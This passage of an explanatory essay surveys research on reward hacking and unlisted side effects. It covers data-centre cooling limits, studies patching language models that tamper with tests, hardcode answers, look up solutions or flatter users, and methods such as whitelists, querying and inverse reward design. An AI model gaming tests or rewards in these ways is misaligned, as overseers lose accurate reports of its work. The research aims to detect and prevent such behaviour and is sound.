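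The rule-based controller takes over if no option remains or if the agent breaks a limit by too much. People at DeepMind or Trane could also switch the agent off whenever its choices worried them. A filter needs no retuning when limits are added, but each new limit may leave the agent fewer options.

Sometimes that set was empty. The researchers traced these cases to conflicting limits, which they corrected with Trane. In other cases, the rule-based controller was taking actions that the agent would also have chosen if its limits had allowed them, so the researchers relaxed those limits. The rule-based controller sometimes broke the limits written for the agent, which suggests that some of them were stricter than the managers' normal practice.

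Strict limits also increase energy use. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) describe an earlier system for Google's data centres, which checked each action against the operators' limits both in the cloud and on site. They kept it within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller energy savings. It still saved about 30% on average, and they planned to widen the range as the technology matured. A Lagrange multiplier would have estimated how much extra energy each limit required. With a filter, engineers must estimate this by comparing the best option with and without the limit, much as Luo and colleagues compared the two controllers.

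### Were any limits missing?

Luo and colleagues write that nobody could list every constraint in advance, but the faulty constraints they describe were all too tight or in conflict. They don't report any case where the agent's behaviour revealed a harm missing from the list.

This is weak evidence that the list was complete, because a missing limit is harder to notice than one that is too tight. A limit that is too tight leaves the agent without options or makes it visibly less efficient than the old controller. When a limit is missing, the agent keeps running, the energy bill falls and all 83 checks can still pass, so somebody has to notice the harm by other means. The paper says that occupants were as comfortable as before, but its evidence is that the readings mostly stayed within the managers' limits.

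An agent that keeps a measurement right at its limit can break the limit undetected if the sensor is wrong. The water supplied to the building could be at most 45°F (about 7°C), as measured by a sensor in the main pipe. Warmer water saves energy, so the agent aimed for exactly 45. The chillers' own sensors read 2 degrees higher than the one in the main pipe, and the agent learned to set the chillers to 47. Luo and colleagues count this as a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor, which it is if the main sensor was accurate. If the main sensor was reading 2 degrees low, the water was really at 47 and the agent was breaking the limit without any sign of it in the data.

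Water consumption is a plausible uncounted harm. The agent saved energy partly by running the cooling towers harder to reduce the load on the chillers. Cooling towers evaporate water, and the paper doesn't report how much they used. Consumption may not have risen, because chillers that use less power also give off less heat for the towers to remove. Since the two controllers alternated, daily water meter readings would have shown whether the agent used more.

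Wear would have been harder to measure. The list included a rule against switching chillers on and off more than once every two hours, but dirt, mineral deposits and corrosion build up over months or years. Both controllers used the same machines on alternate days, so an inspection at the end couldn't have shown which one had caused the damage.

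## Language models trained against a growing list of patches

The engineers who ran the cooling trials collected most of their limits before the agent started work. People who train language models often add limits as they go, patching each exploit once somebody notices it, as the programmers did in Yudkowsky's story. If repeated patching works, the model should eventually run out of exploits it can find.

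In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained models inside simulated regulations and banned each loophole the models used. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) penalised a model for cheating on number puzzles and then checked whether it cheated less elsewhere. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi searched for exploits before training began.

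| | Liu and colleagues | Khalifa and colleagues | *MiMo-V2.6* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the patch | A language model, after each exploit | The researchers, before training | The developers, after each search or audit |
| What the patch changes | The rules a plan must obey, but not the scoring | The reward for cheating | The environments, and the reward for confirmed cheating |
| Search for exploits before training | No | No | Yes |
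| What the results measure | Number of exploits | Cross-effect on other tests | Number of exploits |

### A hundred rounds of new rules

Liu and colleagues built 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, they took real regulations, such as those on drug patents, and removed the amendments that had later closed known loopholes. A language model reads the rules and the scoring system, then writes a plan to score as many points as possible, without being told to look for loopholes. A second model works out the plan's actions, their consequences and the points they earn.

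The trained model writes six plans per round. A plan that breaks any patch, a written rule against an earlier exploit, gets zero reward. Any other valid plan gets 1 if it beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, plus up to 1 more for its rank within the round. A language model then writes a new patch for each successful exploit, and the trained model reads it in the next round.

After ten rounds, the trained model had found 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments closed. The same model without training found 43%, although it also saw a growing list of patches. The researchers then extended training to 100 rounds in five of the systems.

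| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that patching doesn't converge, because the number of loopholes kept growing through all 100 rounds. But a running total can't fall, and convergence depends on how many new loopholes each round adds, which the totals don't show. The salary cap yielded only about one new loophole every eight rounds. The best score came in the first half of every run, so the later exploits earned less than the earlier ones.

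The last column is harder to interpret. If a plan passes by obeying every patch, as the reward rule suggests, almost none of the model's plans were allowed by the end. The patches may have been blocking exploits, or the list may have grown so long that it ruled out harmless plans too. The researchers don't report how many harmless plans it ruled out.

### Patches that left the mechanism in place

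Liu and colleagues found that many patches addressed the visible form of an exploit but not the mechanism behind it. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, later plans followed the wording of the patches but kept the same underlying exploit.

Liu and colleagues kept the simulator's scoring fixed, so no patch in these experiments changed how many points an exploit earned. The model only had to find a version that the patch didn't cover. Suppose a school earns points for its graduation rate and raises the rate by moving weak students elsewhere before the count. If a rule bans transfers in the final term, the school can still raise its rate by moving the students a term earlier. Counting every student who ever enrolled would repair the score, because moving students would no longer raise the rate.

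Larger penalties didn't solve this either. The researchers multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by values from 0 to 20. Higher values delayed the first exploit but had little effect on the share of known loopholes the model eventually found, likely because a larger penalty doesn't affect a plan that never triggers it.

Some of the patches did address the mechanism. In the drug-patent system, the first patch matched a change the US Congress made in 2003, and the next ones resembled limits that followed from a 2013 Supreme Court ruling. Later patches resembled bills that Congress has not passed.

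Liu and colleagues also asked a language model to estimate how many independent rules it would take to close each loophole. On average, loopholes found through training needed about as many rules as those found by an evolutionary search that left the model unchanged. But when the researchers tested both kinds against the same growing list of rules for five rounds, the loopholes found through training survived much longer. The number of rules a loophole needs therefore poorly predicts how long it will last. In the 100-round runs, the patch writer added 198 patches for 219 loopholes, which is too few if many loopholes need more than one.

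These results are all counts of exploits. To measure a cross-effect, the researchers would also have to train a model for 100 rounds without patches and compare how often it used each loophole. The programming experiment in which researchers blocked two of three known exploits provides better evidence of substitution, because the model's cheating moved mostly to the third.

### A penalty that reduced cheating elsewhere

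In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file for its answer and another with the test that checks it. Because the model can edit both files, it can pass by tampering with the test or changing the puzzle. Passing the test is the proxy reward, and solving the original puzzle is the true objective.

The researchers first trained models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, which had cheated in roughly 1.2% of them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward passing the test. The model most prone to cheating, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles. In further runs they added a penalty p of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so that an attempt earned

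- 1 if it passed the test and solved the puzzle,
- 1 − p if it passed without solving the puzzle,
- 0 if it failed the test.

After cheating fell below 20%, the researchers tested the model on HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, two sets of programming problems not used in training. As the penalty increased, the share of cheating among solutions that passed the visible tests fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset.

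These are cross-effects of −0.23 and −0.11, so cheating on the puzzle and cheating on the other problems were complements. Before any of this training, the model's cheating rate on HumanEval was 0.03, so the penalty prevented about two thirds of the increase. It did so even though it had never covered the kind of cheating the model used there. On HumanEval, the model wrote the expected answers to the visible tests directly into its programs, rather than overriding the test as it had in training.

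However, nobody was rewarding the model for cheating on those other problems, whereas the model that lost two of its three exploits still earned reward from the third. The two findings are compatible because a penalty may weaken a general habit of cheating while continued reward for an open exploit builds it up again. Researchers could test this by penalising tampering on the puzzles while still rewarding the model on problems where it can cheat in the other way.

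Unlike most patches, the penalty also covered every way of cheating on the puzzle, as the list of costs did in the cleaning gridworld. It still left some incentive to cheat. On a puzzle the model can't solve, cheating earns 0.25 points even under the largest penalty, while an honest failure earns nothing. If the model solves a share q of the puzzles, honest work beats constant cheating only when q is above 1 − p, which is 0.75 for the smallest penalty and 0.25 for the largest.

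A strict instruction not to tamper with the test suppressed cheating faster than the penalty did, but the share of puzzles the model really solved dropped to zero. The best result came from removing the cheating examples, 1.2% of the total, before any training. Cheating then stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

### When the detector generalises

A penalty for one kind of exploit can also extend to others because its detector flags more than it was built to recognise. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise one kind of exploit from the internal activity of a reward model, a neural network that scores a language model's answers. They then cut the reward for any answer the detector flagged. They measured three kinds of exploit: sycophancy (giving up a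 correct answer when the user disagrees), padding answers, and cheating on code.

| Detector trained on | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

Each detector also reduced the two exploits it hadn't been trained on. These six reductions are stronger evidence than the puzzle results in one respect, because the reward model still favoured the other exploits. But those exploits were no longer fully uncounted. The detector trained on sycophancy was also fairly good at recognising padding, so it partly penalised padding too. The code detector was only slightly better than chance at recognising sycophancy or padding, as were the detectors for those exploits at recognising code exploits, and the reductions in these cases were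 mostly smaller.

### Searching for exploits before training

Xiaomi's developers trained their models on coding tasks, including bug repairs in real software projects. Many of these bugs already have a published fix, and the models sometimes looked it up instead of working it out. The developers deleted leftover files that could reveal solutions and restricted network access, then had a dedicated agent search for remaining exploits. It found many that nobody had seen during training. The developers kept repairing the environments and rerunning the search until the agent found no exploits in any of them.

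They also kept checking during training, using an automated grader that gave zero reward to attempts it confirmed as cheating. The recorded share of such attempts stayed below 2%. By comparison, *Maco-RL* (2026) describes removing leaks found after models had started using them. In one early run, 12% of all attempts in one set of coding environments relied on exposed solutions, as did 43% of rewarded attempts. The contrast suggests that searching first helps, but the models and tasks differed too much to measure the size of the benefit.

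Xiaomi's figures count detected exploits and include no comparison run on the unrepaired environments. The developers compared training with and without a version of the grader. Models trained without it increasingly hid errors and loosened checks to pass tests, while models trained with it made smaller, more precise changes. The grader also ranked solutions by how well they avoided unnecessary changes and unintended effects, so this result isn't a cross-effect on an uncounted harm.

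Whether a search finds an exploit also depends on which model is searching. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had two models attack the same 49 coding tasks. The weaker model found exploits in 22% of them and the stronger one in 58%. Three runs of the stronger model each found 28 or 29 exploitable tasks, but together they found 35. A single run of even a strong model can therefore miss exploits that another run would find.

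Automatic repairs need checking too. In Rajan's audit, 62% of the tests that a language model wrote to block exploits also rejected the correct solution. Training on those tests would have penalized a model for solving the task correctly. A second model, acting as judge, reported that seven exploitable tasks had been repaired, but Rajan ran the tests and found that only one had been.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) builds such checks into a repeated cycle. One model attacks a task while reading the code that grades it, and another repairs the grading or restricts which files reach it. The repair counts only if known correct solutions still pass and a fresh model can solve the task honestly. Then the attacker tries again. These patches repair the reward itself, which Liu and colleagues' patches could not do.

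The researchers then asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to cheat on 102 repaired tasks. The repairs cut its cheating success rate from 70% of attempts to 12%, while its success rate at honest work barely changed, from 93% to 91%. When it could read the grading code, its cheating success rate fell from 99% to 63%. A single repair based on up to 15 collected exploits, with the same checks, reduced that rate only to 83%. Repeated search therefore found weaknesses that one round of patching missed. Cheating fell at every checkpoint the researchers measured but remained far from zero. The researchers didn't train a model on the repaired tasks, so these results also count exploits and don't show what a model would do instead after further training.

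Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested four protective measures separately and together on 13 existing models. Without any of them, the models used exploits in 6.5% of runs. Each measure alone lowered this to between 3.8% and 5.2%, and all four together lowered it to 0.8%. These totals cover six kinds of exploit, so each measure reduced exploit use overall even if models switched from one kind to another. Thaman doesn't break down each measure's results by kind of exploit, so it's unclear whether any individual kind became more common.

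Thaman also made the tasks harder without adding new exploits. Every model then cheated more, including two that had never cheated on the standard versions. An exploit that looked unattractive in a search or an audit can therefore become worth using when the task gets harder to do honestly.

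## Ways to cover costs that nobody listed

Developers can patch an exploit only after a person or a search has found it. An impact penalty can be applied before then, but it also discourages good changes. Other researchers have looked for more selective methods, in which an agent avoids unlisted effects until it has permission, asks about them, or works out what people would have listed.

Most of these methods describe the world through features, which are measurements such as the number of broken vases or whether a carpet is clean. If a designer has to supply the features in advance, they can leave out one that matters, just as they can leave out a cost.

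### Permitting only approved changes

A whitelist is a list of what an AI may do, like the approved categories that Yudkowsky recommends on Arbital. *Worrying about the Vase* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2018) turned the idea into a penalty. The agent divides what it sees into objects and estimates what each one is, for example 95% likely to be a vase and 5% a broken vase. When its actions shift probability from one class to another, it loses reward in proportion to the shift, unless that change is on the whitelist. The whitelist comes from examples of acceptable changes, such as videos. Each entry allows a change in one direction only, so an agent that may mend vases can still be penalized for breaking them.

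TurnTrout tested whitelisting in 100 random gridworlds where agents earned reward for reaching a goal quickly. An ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. With reasonable levels of sensor noise, the agent with a whitelist broke none, even though it had no specific penalty for breaking vases.

In the delivery example, if the whitelist leaves out broken vases, dirty carpets and crushed flowers, a large enough penalty for effects not on the list would make the robot take the corridor from the start. The owner would get 3 points without three rounds of bans. But if every route also scrapes the door frame, and scraped frames aren't on the whitelist either, the same penalty keeps the robot from delivering anything. TurnTrout accepts missed opportunities from an incomplete whitelist in exchange for avoiding unsafe behaviour.

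The drawback is greater for broader tasks. In the LessWrong thread *worrying about the vase whitelisting*, one commenter pointed out that an AI can't carry out an order such as "make money" without causing many side effects. It would need a detailed model of the user's values to choose among them, and with that model it could also do smaller tasks safely without a whitelist. Another participant replied that people may not know whether an AI has the right values, so a limit on its impact is still useful as a backup.

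A whitelist protects only against changes that the agent's object classes can represent. In TurnTrout's example, passing a strong magnet over a hard drive destroys the data, but the object is still a hard drive, so the agent receives no penalty. An agent can also change how it divides up the world. If it has learned not to break up a tiled floor and later comes to see the floor as many separate tiles, it may no longer count removing them as a change. The penalty also applies to changes that people cause, which gives the agent a reason to interfere, as in the sushi test.

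### Asking before changing something

An agent can recover some of the lost usefulness by asking for permission. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts features into those the agent may change, those it must not change and those it has no instructions about. The agent treats this last group as forbidden until the user permits a change. Since asking about every feature would be tedious, the agent asks only a few questions whose answers could improve its plan.

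In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and others require opening a door and sometimes moving a box that might hold something fragile. The robot works out its best route for different combinations of answers the user might give, then drops from its list of questions every feature that none of these routes would change. This leaves the carpet, two boxes and one door. The robot doesn't need to ask about the third box because it wouldn't move that box whatever the user said.

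If the robot can ask about only k features, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret. A question's regret is the extra reward that a different question could have led to, given what the user really permits. Suppose the robot in the delivery example can ask about one kind of damage. Without permission for any damage, it takes the corridor and earns a reward of 3.

| Question about | Worst case | Reward after this question | Reward after the best question | Regret |
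|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vases | Only carpet damage is allowed | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Carpet | Only vase damage is allowed | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Flower bed | Only vase damage is allowed | 3 | 8 | 5 |

The robot therefore asks about the vases. The owner refuses, and the robot keeps to the corridor.

Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm on 1,500 layouts of a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets. It matched the questions found by exhaustive search and took less time. A simpler greedy method often did as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but fell behind as that number grew. The experiment measured the quality of the questions and didn't test safety, because every layout had a carpet-free path and the robot knew what would dirty a carpet.

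The main weakness of Zhang and colleagues' method is its assumption that the agent has a complete model of its world, including every relevant feature. A robot whose model includes the carpet's cleanliness will protect the carpet even if the user never mentions it. If the model lacks that feature, walking on the carpet changes nothing in the model, so the robot neither avoids the carpet nor asks about it.

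The 2018 method also assumes that the agent starts with at least one safe plan. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, drops this assumption. Its agent tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with the fewest questions on average. A robot that would scrape the door frame on every route could then ask whether scraping it is acceptable instead of staying still.

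### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, so the reward is better evidence of what the designer wants in those situations than in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that builds on this idea. In the paper's gridworld, Lavaland, a designer tests a robot on maps of dirt and grass, and rewards it for reaching a target while keeping off the grass. The robot later crosses maps that also contain lava, which the designer never considered.

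Let φ count a route's features, such as the cells of grass and lava it crosses, and let w be the weights on those features, so the route's reward is w·φ. The designer writes the weights w̃, which may differ from the true weights. The robot then reasons in four steps.

1. It works out how it would behave in the training environment if it followed w̃. The average feature counts of that behaviour are φ̃.
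2. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training. If the true weights are w, the chance of writing w̃ is proportional to exp(β w·φ̃), where β represents how good the designer is at this.
3. It applies Bayes' rule to get the probability of each possible set of true weights:

   P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the probability before seeing the written reward, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.
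4. It draws a sample of weights from this distribution and chooses the route that does best when each step is scored with the worst weights in the sample.

As an invented example, suppose the designer can write only two rewards, one that discourages grass and one that encourages it. In training, the robot would cross no grass under the first and four cells of it under the second. The true weight on grass is −1 or +1, and the true weight on lava is −10, 0 or +10, with all combinations equally likely at first. The designer writes the reward that discourages grass. With β = 1, a designer who dislikes grass would choose it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%, and one who likes grass would choose it with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or 2%. The robot is therefore 98% sure that grass is bad. It has learned nothing about lava, because no training route crosses any, so the three lava weights are still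 equally likely.

Planning for the worst case is essential. The average lava weight is 0, so a robot that planned for the average would cross lava to save a few steps. With the worst-case weight of −10, it goes around.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested robots on maps where lava covered 5% of the cells. Robots that used inverse reward design touched lava much less often than robots that optimized the written reward as given. The method also helped when a robot had two sensors that had always agreed in training, but one of them registered lava as the target. The robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

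The same caution keeps the robot away from good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava, because it can't tell which new things are bad. They expected the solution to depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions.

In a harder version of the experiment, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 sensor readings for each cell. The designer fitted a reward to samples of grass, dirt and target. Many other rewards fit those samples equally well but give different values to readings from lava, so the robot still avoided it. Nobody had to name lava in advance, but the sensors had to respond to it differently. The robot did much worse when it used a classifier that labelled every cell as grass, dirt or target, partly because the classifier could label lava as the target.

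Among these methods, this is the best evidence that an agent can avoid a harm without a feature designed for it. But the rewards the agent considers must include one close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only rewards that were weighted sums of features, and they warn that if the features were each cell's red, green and blue values, probably no such sum would represent the true reward well. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on their method, also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features specified beforehand.

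Inverse reward design protects against things that were absent from the training environment, but not against things that were present and that the designer overlooked. Suppose the training environment had contained vases and the written reward had sent the robot through them. Under the assumption in step 2, the robot would treat the broken vases as evidence that the designer doesn't mind breaking them. The method therefore wouldn't help the owner in the delivery example, who forgot about vases that were there all along.

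### Reading preferences from a room

A robot can also infer what people care about from the state of a room before it starts work there. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out that people have usually arranged the room to suit themselves by then. If someone has been walking around a fragile vase and it is still intact, that person probably cares about it.

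For each set of preferences θ that the occupant, Alice, might have, their algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the room's present state, s₀. This gives p(s₀ | θ). It then looks for the preferences that make s₀ most likely, taking into account how plausible they were beforehand, and adds them to the robot's stated reward. For example, suppose half of Alice's convenient routes would break the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, it would survive one trip half the time, but ten trips only about one time in a thousand. The longer she has lived there, the more strongly an intact vase suggests that she cares about it.

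The researchers compared their method with the stated reward alone, a penalty on any departure from the room's starting features, and relative reachability. The table shows results from four tests in which the stated reward covered only reaching a door.

| Agent | Vase in the way | Moving toy train | Train that needs a battery | Vase far from Alice's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reward only | fail | fail | fail | fail |
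| Penalty on departures from the start | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Preferences inferred from the room | pass | pass | pass | fail |

In the second test, the agent penalized for departures from the starting state immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is. The same incentive led SafeLife agents to destroy spawners. In the third test, the robot had to use up a battery to keep the train running, which both penalties counted as a side effect. The inference method inferred from a missing battery and a running train that Alice would approve of using the battery.

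The method failed the fourth test. Alice's known starting point and goal gave her no reason to go near the vase, so the fact that it was intact was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered histories in which she would have passed the vase, and so it avoided the vase. This protection is fragile because it depended on the robot having less information.

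Shah and colleagues supplied all the features by hand, including the number of broken vases, and gave the robot an exact model of how the room works. They describe both as unrealistic. The algorithm also wouldn't infer preferences that leave no trace of human effort. People want oxygen in the air, for instance, but the atmosphere contains it in spite of what people do.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the handmade features with learned ones and trained a model to simulate human actions backwards in time. The resulting agents could reproduce a movement skill in a physics simulator from a single snapshot of somebody performing it. Learned features remove much of the manual work, but they may leave out whatever is rare in the training data, and copying a skill doesn't test whether an agent avoids side effects nobody mentioned.

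### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

A robot can learn more from watching people work than from seeing only the room they leave behind. In inverse constraint learning, the robot knows the reward and watches an expert earn it while obeying constraints that nobody has written down. Training alternates between two steps (*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, 2025). The first finds the policy that earns the most reward under the current guess at the constraint. The second adjusts the guess to separate the states this policy visits from the states the expert visits. The learned constraint therefore forbids behaviour that would have earned a high reward but that the expert avoided.

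If the owner in the delivery example always carries parcels through the corridor, this method can infer all three bans from one demonstration, because the three banned routes are all faster. But if there is also a nine-minute route through a room where a baby is sleeping, the owner's choice of the seven-minute corridor is no evidence about whether that route is harmful, because it would be slower even if it were harmless. If somebody later blocks the corridor, the robot may take the nine-minute route and wake the baby.

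The demonstration also fits many different constraints, including "don't break vases, dirty carpets or crush flowers" and "never leave the corridor". *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) reports that earlier methods often learned constraints like the second, which forbid everything the expert didn't do. It proposes finding one constraint that fits demonstrations of several tasks. For example, an owner who leaves the corridor to water the plants shows that leaving it isn't forbidden in itself.

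Inferring constraints from the owner's behaviour is even harder if the robot doesn't know the reward, because the owner might take the corridor only for its nice view. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes that many combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behaviour. It also suggests that if the expert makes mistakes, its method would learn constraints that make those mistakes look like the best choice.

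Even a constraint that fits well may not carry over to another robot. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that inverse constraint learning recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the states in which failure has already happened. A careful driver avoids both, but the point at which failure becomes inevitable depends on the vehicle. At 20 metres per second, for example, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, while a truck that brakes at 5 needs 40. A constraint learned from the car would let the truck get within 30 metres of a wall at that speed, too close to stop.

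Recent methods address parts of this ambiguity. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses unlabelled demonstrations from people with different preferences. It sorts the demonstrations into groups, then infers each group's preferences and one set of constraints that all the groups share. If people who like the view and people who don't both avoid the carpet, a shared constraint explains this better than taste does. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) tries to learn from fewer demonstrations by using several estimates of the unknown constraint to guide learning. Its tests included a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm.

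*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) taught a simulated quadcopter and a simulated swimming robot to avoid collisions without examples of unsafe behaviour. This helps with harms that nobody wants to demonstrate. However, a rule about collisions can be written in terms of positions, which such robots already track. If an expert avoids a room because a baby is sleeping there, a robot that tracks only positions can learn to avoid that room, but it won't adjust when someone moves the cradle to another one.

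### Learning from complaints after deployment

Sometimes people recognise a side effect only when they see it. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, let a robot learn from people's feedback. The robot uses this feedback to train a model that predicts the penalty for actions nobody has commented on, and then makes a new plan. The task comes first, but the designer lets the robot give up a certain amount of reward, called the slack, to reduce harm.

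In the delivery example, the best route earns 8 and the corridor earns 3, so the robot needs a slack of 5 to avoid all harm. With a slack of 2, it could choose only among the vases, the carpet and the flower bed, and would take the flower bed because it is the least harmful. The researchers calculate the slack in the same way, by comparing the best plan with the best harmless plan. In their experiments, when the harm was avoidable, the slack needed was typically within 15% of the cost of the task.

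Researchers tested several kinds of feedback on a robot pushing a box across a room with rugs and on a simulated car that could splash pedestrians. Corrections, in which a person stops the robot and shows it an acceptable action, needed the fewest examples. Asking a person to approve randomly chosen actions greatly reduced the harm after about 500 questions, as long as the person also disapproved of mild side effects. Demonstrations were less reliable because the robot learned nothing about places they didn't cover and treated any action different from the person's as harmful.

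The researchers then removed the floor type from the box-pushing robot's description of the world, since the task didn't require it. The robot became worse at avoiding the rugs. To see why, suppose that rugs cover a fifth of the floor and pushing the box over one has a penalty of 10. If the description includes only whether the robot is pushing the box, the robot receives a penalty of 10 for some pushes and 0 for others, and can learn at best that the average is 2. Since this average is the same everywhere, the robot has no reason to go around a rug.

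People noticed the harm and reported it correctly, but more feedback wouldn't have fixed the problem because the robot had no feature that represented the harm. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that the omission can move to the robot's list of features.

Some harms also depend on what happened earlier. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects* (Srivastava, 2023), a passenger tolerates a self-driving car that splashes through one puddle but objects if it keeps splashing through them. The car's description of the world may omit how many puddles it has already crossed. Srivastava's method learns a small memory from feedback on whole journeys, then plans with a limit on predicted side effects. The designer doesn't have to specify what the memory should track, but the car still has to observe something about the puddles.

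### Moving the vases

People can also change the environment instead of the robot, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call environment shaping. The robot shows a person some of the routes it plans to take, and the person chooses a change to the room, such as moving a vase or covering a rug with a protective sheet. The best change is the one that reduces harm the most after subtracting its cost. The robot then plans again, and the person undoes the change if it stops the robot from doing its task or doesn't reduce the harm.

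In the delivery example, the owner could put the vases on a shelf. The robot would keep taking its two-minute route rather than switch to the carpet, because its own reward wouldn't change. That route would now be worth 8 to the owner, minus the effort of moving the vases, while the best that any set of bans can achieve is 3. A gate across the route, however, would work like a ban and send the robot over the carpet.

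In the box-pushing experiment, the person had 24 possible changes to choose from. After seeing at most five routes, they could find a change that prevented all the side effects without slowing the robot down. Learning from feedback failed in the same test because the robot wasn't allowed any extra cost and couldn't represent the rug. In a driving test with potholes, where the car could accept up to 25% more cost, considering every change prevented all the harm after ten sample routes, while considering just four changes prevented only some of it.

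Environment shaping is the only one of these methods that works when the robot has no representation of the harm, though the person must then represent it instead. In the experiments, the researchers replaced the person with a program that already knew the penalty for each side effect and had a list of possible changes, so they didn't test whether people would notice the harm or think of a remedy. Saisubramanian and colleagues limited both their methods to side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous. They also warn that a permanent change to a room can interfere with other robots or later tasks, and may create new side effects.
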